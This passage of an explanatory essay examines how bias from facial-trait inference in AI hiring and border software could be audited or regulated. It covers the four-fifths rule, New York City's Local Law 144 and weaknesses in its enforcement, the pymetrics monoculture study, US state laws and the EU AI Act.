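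| Question | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Does a chatbot favour competent-looking faces? | Black-box access |
| Does a photograph change a hiring product's score? | Permission to submit test files, and the scores |
| How strong is a preference when the answer never changes? | Answer probabilities or detailed scores |
| Whom did an employer reject, and did recruiters overrule the software? | The employer's logs |
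| Does the product send photographs to the model? | Technical documents or logs |

Outsiders can therefore carry out most of the procedure on a public chatbot. The result may not apply to a hiring product built on the same chatbot, because the vendor can add its own instructions or leave out the pictures. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access to the specific system, since repeated queries show how it would behave in practice. This minimum requirement is compatible with the argument that black-box access is not enough. Queries can show that a face changes a product's score, but not why, or how often this happens to real applicants.

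Companies have sometimes allowed more. According to *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), auditors of the candidate-screening software made by Pymetrics had grey-box access.

An auditor with access to real applications could also test individual decisions. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a method of neutralising details linked to a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, and resubmitting the application. The auditor only needs to be able to query the scoring system. For faces, the auditor could replace an applicant's photograph with a version edited to look average on the trait and see whether the decision changes. If a recruiter made the final choice, the auditor would still need the logs to tell whether the applicant missed out on an interview because of their face.

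## Would the audits that laws require find this bias?

The audits that laws require would probably not find this bias. The best-known audit law, New York City's, requires employers to compare how often software selects people of different sexes and races, but not to test whether facial features affect its choices. As the example of downturned mouths showed, this comparison misses a bias against a facial feature that is equally common in every group.

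### The four-fifths rule

Audits of hiring software usually borrow a rule that American regulators adopted in 1978. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate (an impact ratio below 0.8) is generally evidence of "adverse impact", meaning that the selection process puts a group at a disadvantage. A smaller gap can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers.

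The usual test of significance is

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the selection rates of the most selected group and the group of interest, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are their numbers of applicants, and *p̂* is the selection rate of the two groups combined. If *z* is at least 1.96, a gap this large would arise by chance less than about 5% of the time. If an employer selects 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the impact ratio is 0.6, but *z* is only 0.9, so the gap could easily be chance. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio is the same but *z* is 2.9.

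Failing the rule does not prove that an employer broke the law. Under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment, an employer can defend a practice that causes a disparity by proving that it is job-related and necessary for the business. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the guidelines that contain the rule supplied the standard method for proving this.

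The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, may soon withdraw those guidelines. In June 2026 the Justice Department told the agency that its guidelines on unequal outcomes were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. The EEOC planned to withdraw them in November, with effect from January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that it sent the proposal to the White House for review. No report of a final rule had appeared by early December. Withdrawal would not change Title VII, so applicants and state agencies could still bring claims.

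The Justice Department's opinion could still make face scores easier to defend. Under it, employers need only show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or serves a valid business purpose. A vendor might argue that the small correlations between photo scores and personality questionnaires meet that standard, though courts may not accept the opinion or the argument.

### What New York City requires

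New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, was the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) sets out employers' duties. An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and, at least ten business days before using the tool, notify applicants who live in the city.

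The auditor has to calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law doesn't require the employer to do anything about a poor result, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

For tools that give scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. This can hide much of a disparity. In the earlier example of two groups with slightly different average scores, the audit would report an impact ratio of 0.85 even if the employer interviewed only the top tenth of candidates, where the ratio is 0.70.

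The law does not cover software that searches for people who have not yet applied, so a recruiter could use scores based on LinkedIn photographs to decide whom to contact without any audit. It also covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. The law firm Fisher Phillips notes that employers can properly consider themselves exempt if managers play the predominant role in decisions. A recruiter who asks a chatbot to assess a CV with a photograph might therefore not need an audit, even though people tend to follow biased recommendations.

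### Have employers complied?

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching for published audits and found 116, from July 2023 to early November 2024. The audits covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies used applicant tracking software. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so outsiders cannot tell which companies without a published audit broke the law and which were exempt. *Null Compliance* uses its title phrase for this situation.

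At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. But 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and the city does not allow auditors to guess. Gerchick and colleagues therefore calculated how far the missing people could change each result. If *a* applicants from a group are known to have applied, *b* of them were selected, and *x* applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies between

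*b* / (*a* + *x*) and (*b* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*)

Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 women and half of the men, and the sex of another 20 applicants is unknown. The published impact ratio for women is 0.90. If all 20 were women, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.75, if the tool rejected them all, to 1.08, if it selected them all. Across the audits that gave enough information, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, since the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

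Some audits revealed even less about the tools. Auditors may use test data when an employer has too few real applicants, and in one audit that data included scores from a random number generator. In another, the test data gave every group the same selection rate. Gerchick and colleagues also found identical results in audits that different employers had posted for HireVue's tools. The law allows employers to share data for an audit, but readers could not tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the results.

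Enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144 has been weak. In December 2025 New York State's Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 among the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The city had received only two complaints in two years, which is unsurprising because applicants who never hear about a tool have no reason to complain about it. The city has committed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

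### What four million real applications showed

Even a well-enforced audit can miss discrimination if it combines results from different jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4.2 million applications that the vendor pymetrics screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Pymetrics scored how applicants played online games and did not judge faces, so the study provides no evidence about facial trait inference. It shows what audits can miss and what can happen when many employers share a vendor.

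The researchers applied the four-fifths rule to all the applications together and then to each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact only if the gap was also statistically significant.

| Group | Selection rate, all positions | Impact ratio, all positions | Positions with adverse impact on the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% |
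| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% |

Every group passes when the positions are combined, but 25.9% of applications from Black applicants and 14.7% of those from Asian applicants went to positions with adverse impact on their own group. These figures are corrected for the false positives that come from testing hundreds of positions. Without that correction, 17.6% of positions had adverse impact on Black applicants.

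Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary, uses warehouse and finance jobs to show how combining data can hide a disparity. Suppose software selects 80 of 100 Black applicants and 60 of 100 White applicants for warehouse jobs, but 30 of 100 Black applicants and 50 of 100 White applicants for finance jobs. In total it selects 110 of 200 from each group, so the combined impact ratio is 1, but the ratio for finance jobs alone is 0.6. New York City lets auditors combine data from different employers and types of job. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors test each position separately.

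About 60% of the applicants had not reported their race, and the researchers tested only positions with at least 30 applicants who had reported it. They expect their results to underestimate the total adverse impact. They had no measure of how well applicants would have performed in the jobs, so they cannot say whether a fairer model would have served employers equally well.

The same records provide some of the first evidence on algorithmic monoculture in real hiring. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them. Pymetrics rejected 41.8% of applicants for an average position, so if the ten decisions were independent, only about 0.02% of these people would have been rejected every time (0.418¹⁰). Employers sometimes shared a model, but this rarely affected the same applicant. More often, different models gave similar weight to the same game results, which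 pymetrics kept for up to 330 days.

Some people might have been rejected everywhere even without a shared vendor, because real applicants differ in ability and ten independent recruiters could all reject the same poorly qualified person. Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an experiment in which other researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections there were no more concentrated than chance would predict. But those researchers had designed the CVs to be about equally appealing, so there was less reason for the same ones to fail everywhere.

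Applying more widely would have helped. When the researchers had pymetrics run 939 of the applicants through 495 models, at least 52 models recommended each applicant. But applicants would have needed about 25 applications to reduce their chance of being rejected everywhere to 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. Applicants can also play the games again after 330 days, but someone whom a shared model scores low because of the shape of their face has no similar way to try again.

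### Illinois, California and Colorado

Other American states have mostly chosen rules that do not require bias audits. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has prohibited uses that discriminate, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). An older Illinois law that deals more directly with faces requires employers to explain how the AI works and obtain the applicant's consent before using it to analyse a recorded interview.

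California's civil rights regulations on automated hiring took effect in October 2025. They state that software analysing facial expressions or tone of voice may discriminate, for instance against disabled people. They don't require employers to test for this, but whether an employer tested can matter in a lawsuit.

Colorado replaced its AI law in May 2026, before the original had taken effect. The old law would have required annual impact assessments, but the new one does not, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. From January 2027, employers must give advance notice of a covered tool. If the tool materially influences a decision against someone, they must also describe its role within 30 days, according to CFO Dive. A rejected applicant might then learn that software scored a video interview, but showing that the face affected the score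 would still require access to the product.

### How the EU's AI Act treats these uses

The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI and classes others as "high-risk", meaning they are legal if the developer and user meet certain duties. The following rules cover the uses most relevant to judging faces.

| Use | Status under the Act |
|---|---|
| Inferring emotions at work or in education from faces, voices or other biometric data | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
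| Sorting people by biometric data to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation | Banned, with limited exceptions |
| Predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | Banned |
| Selecting or evaluating job applicants | High-risk |
| Lie detection and risk assessment of travellers by border authorities | High-risk |
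| Inferring emotions in other settings, such as a companion robot at home | High-risk |

The bans have applied since February 2025. The duties for high-risk systems include managing risks, checking training data for bias, keeping logs and arranging human oversight. These duties were due to apply to hiring and border systems in August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

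The European Commission states in its February 2025 guidelines that the ban on inferring emotions at work also protects job applicants. A video interview tool that scores enthusiasm from an applicant's expressions is therefore illegal in the EU. The ban doesn't cover border checks, so a successor to iBorderCtrl could be legal as a high-risk system.

A trustworthiness score from a still photograph is harder to classify under the Act. Trustworthiness is a lasting trait, while the Act defines emotion recognition as inferring "emotions or intentions". The Act's preamble lists personality traits among the categories into which a biometric system might sort people, but the ban on such sorting covers only the sensitive characteristics in the table. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a banned system that infers social media users' political orientation from their photographs to send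 them political messages. The ban does not appear to cover inferring trustworthiness from the same photographs.

How the Act treats the score then depends mainly on its purpose. If the police used the score as their only basis for predicting who would commit a crime, the ban on such predictions would probably apply. If an employer used it to choose applicants, it would be part of a high-risk system, which the Act allows if the developer and employer meet their duties. Data protection and equality law could still prevent its use.

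This distinction between emotions and traits is hard to defend psychologically, because neutral faces look more trustworthy when they resemble happy ones. A vendor could rename a score from "friendly mood" to "friendly personality" without changing how it is calculated. A regulator might disregard the new name, but the wording of the Act leaves room for dispute.

### Characteristics that nobody records

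Local Law 144 takes its categories from a federal report on the race and sex of employees. That report, which the EEOC (2026) has proposed to abolish, does not cover facial traits, and people could not reliably say how trustworthy their own faces look.

Adding facial traits to the audit would not give rejected applicants a legal claim in most places, because few laws prohibit discrimination by appearance. France's labour code is an exception. In the United States, the District of Columbia protects personal appearance and Michigan protects height and weight. Disability law covers some people with facial differences, including those with severe disfigurements in Britain. Someone with an unremarkable face that looks untrustworthy usually has no protection unless the bias is linked to race, sex, age or another protected characteristic.

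The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems could leave the same gap. Developers have to check their data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The main EU employment laws cover sex, race, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, but not facial features. A developer could test many demographic groups without checking whether faces that look less competent get lower scores.

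Bommasani and colleagues identify a similar problem with people whom algorithms reject everywhere. These people may have no protected characteristic in common, and no one can tell from each employer's anonymous totals that the same person failed repeatedly. The researchers suggest that agencies use their powers to obtain vendors' records, and that legislators consider giving researchers access. To detect bias based on facial traits, those records would need to include the pictures or the results of experiments with edited pictures.

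### Should the law ban such judgements or require audits?

The first argument for a ban is that judgments of character from faces are inaccurate. An audit could find that software treats men and women equally even though it misjudges both. A ban would also be easier to enforce in one respect, because an inspector would only need to show that a product scores character from faces, not how much harm it does. New York's experience suggests that agencies struggle to enforce more complicated rules.

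Supporters of audited use can reply that a ban leaves applicants with human interviewers, who also judge faces but keep no record of how they do it. Software at least gives answers that an auditor can reproduce and a developer can correct. A broad ban might also stop researchers from producing trait scores to study bias. It would be hard to apply to general-purpose chatbots, which infer traits from faces even if nobody designed or sold them to do so.

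Employers can also use software that scores only an applicant's words, as HireVue now does for recorded interviews, which weakens the argument for face scores based on comparison with human interviewers. A defender of face scores in hiring would have to show that adding them to such software improves its predictions of job performance, using a measure of performance that does not depend on how people react to the worker's face. No published study has shown this. Until one does, there is a good case for banning products that deliberately score job applicants' character from their faces, with an exception for research.

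Border screening is similar, except that officials need the picture to check identity. A ban could allow that check but still forbid the software from judging honesty or dangerousness.

Neither ban would deal with systems that need images of people for other reasons, such as a companion robot that uses its camera to avoid collisions, or a chatbot that reads a CV with a photograph on it. How these systems judge faces may affect what they do without appearing as a score. They need audits that test how a face affects their output or behaviour, whether or not the law bans explicit scoring.
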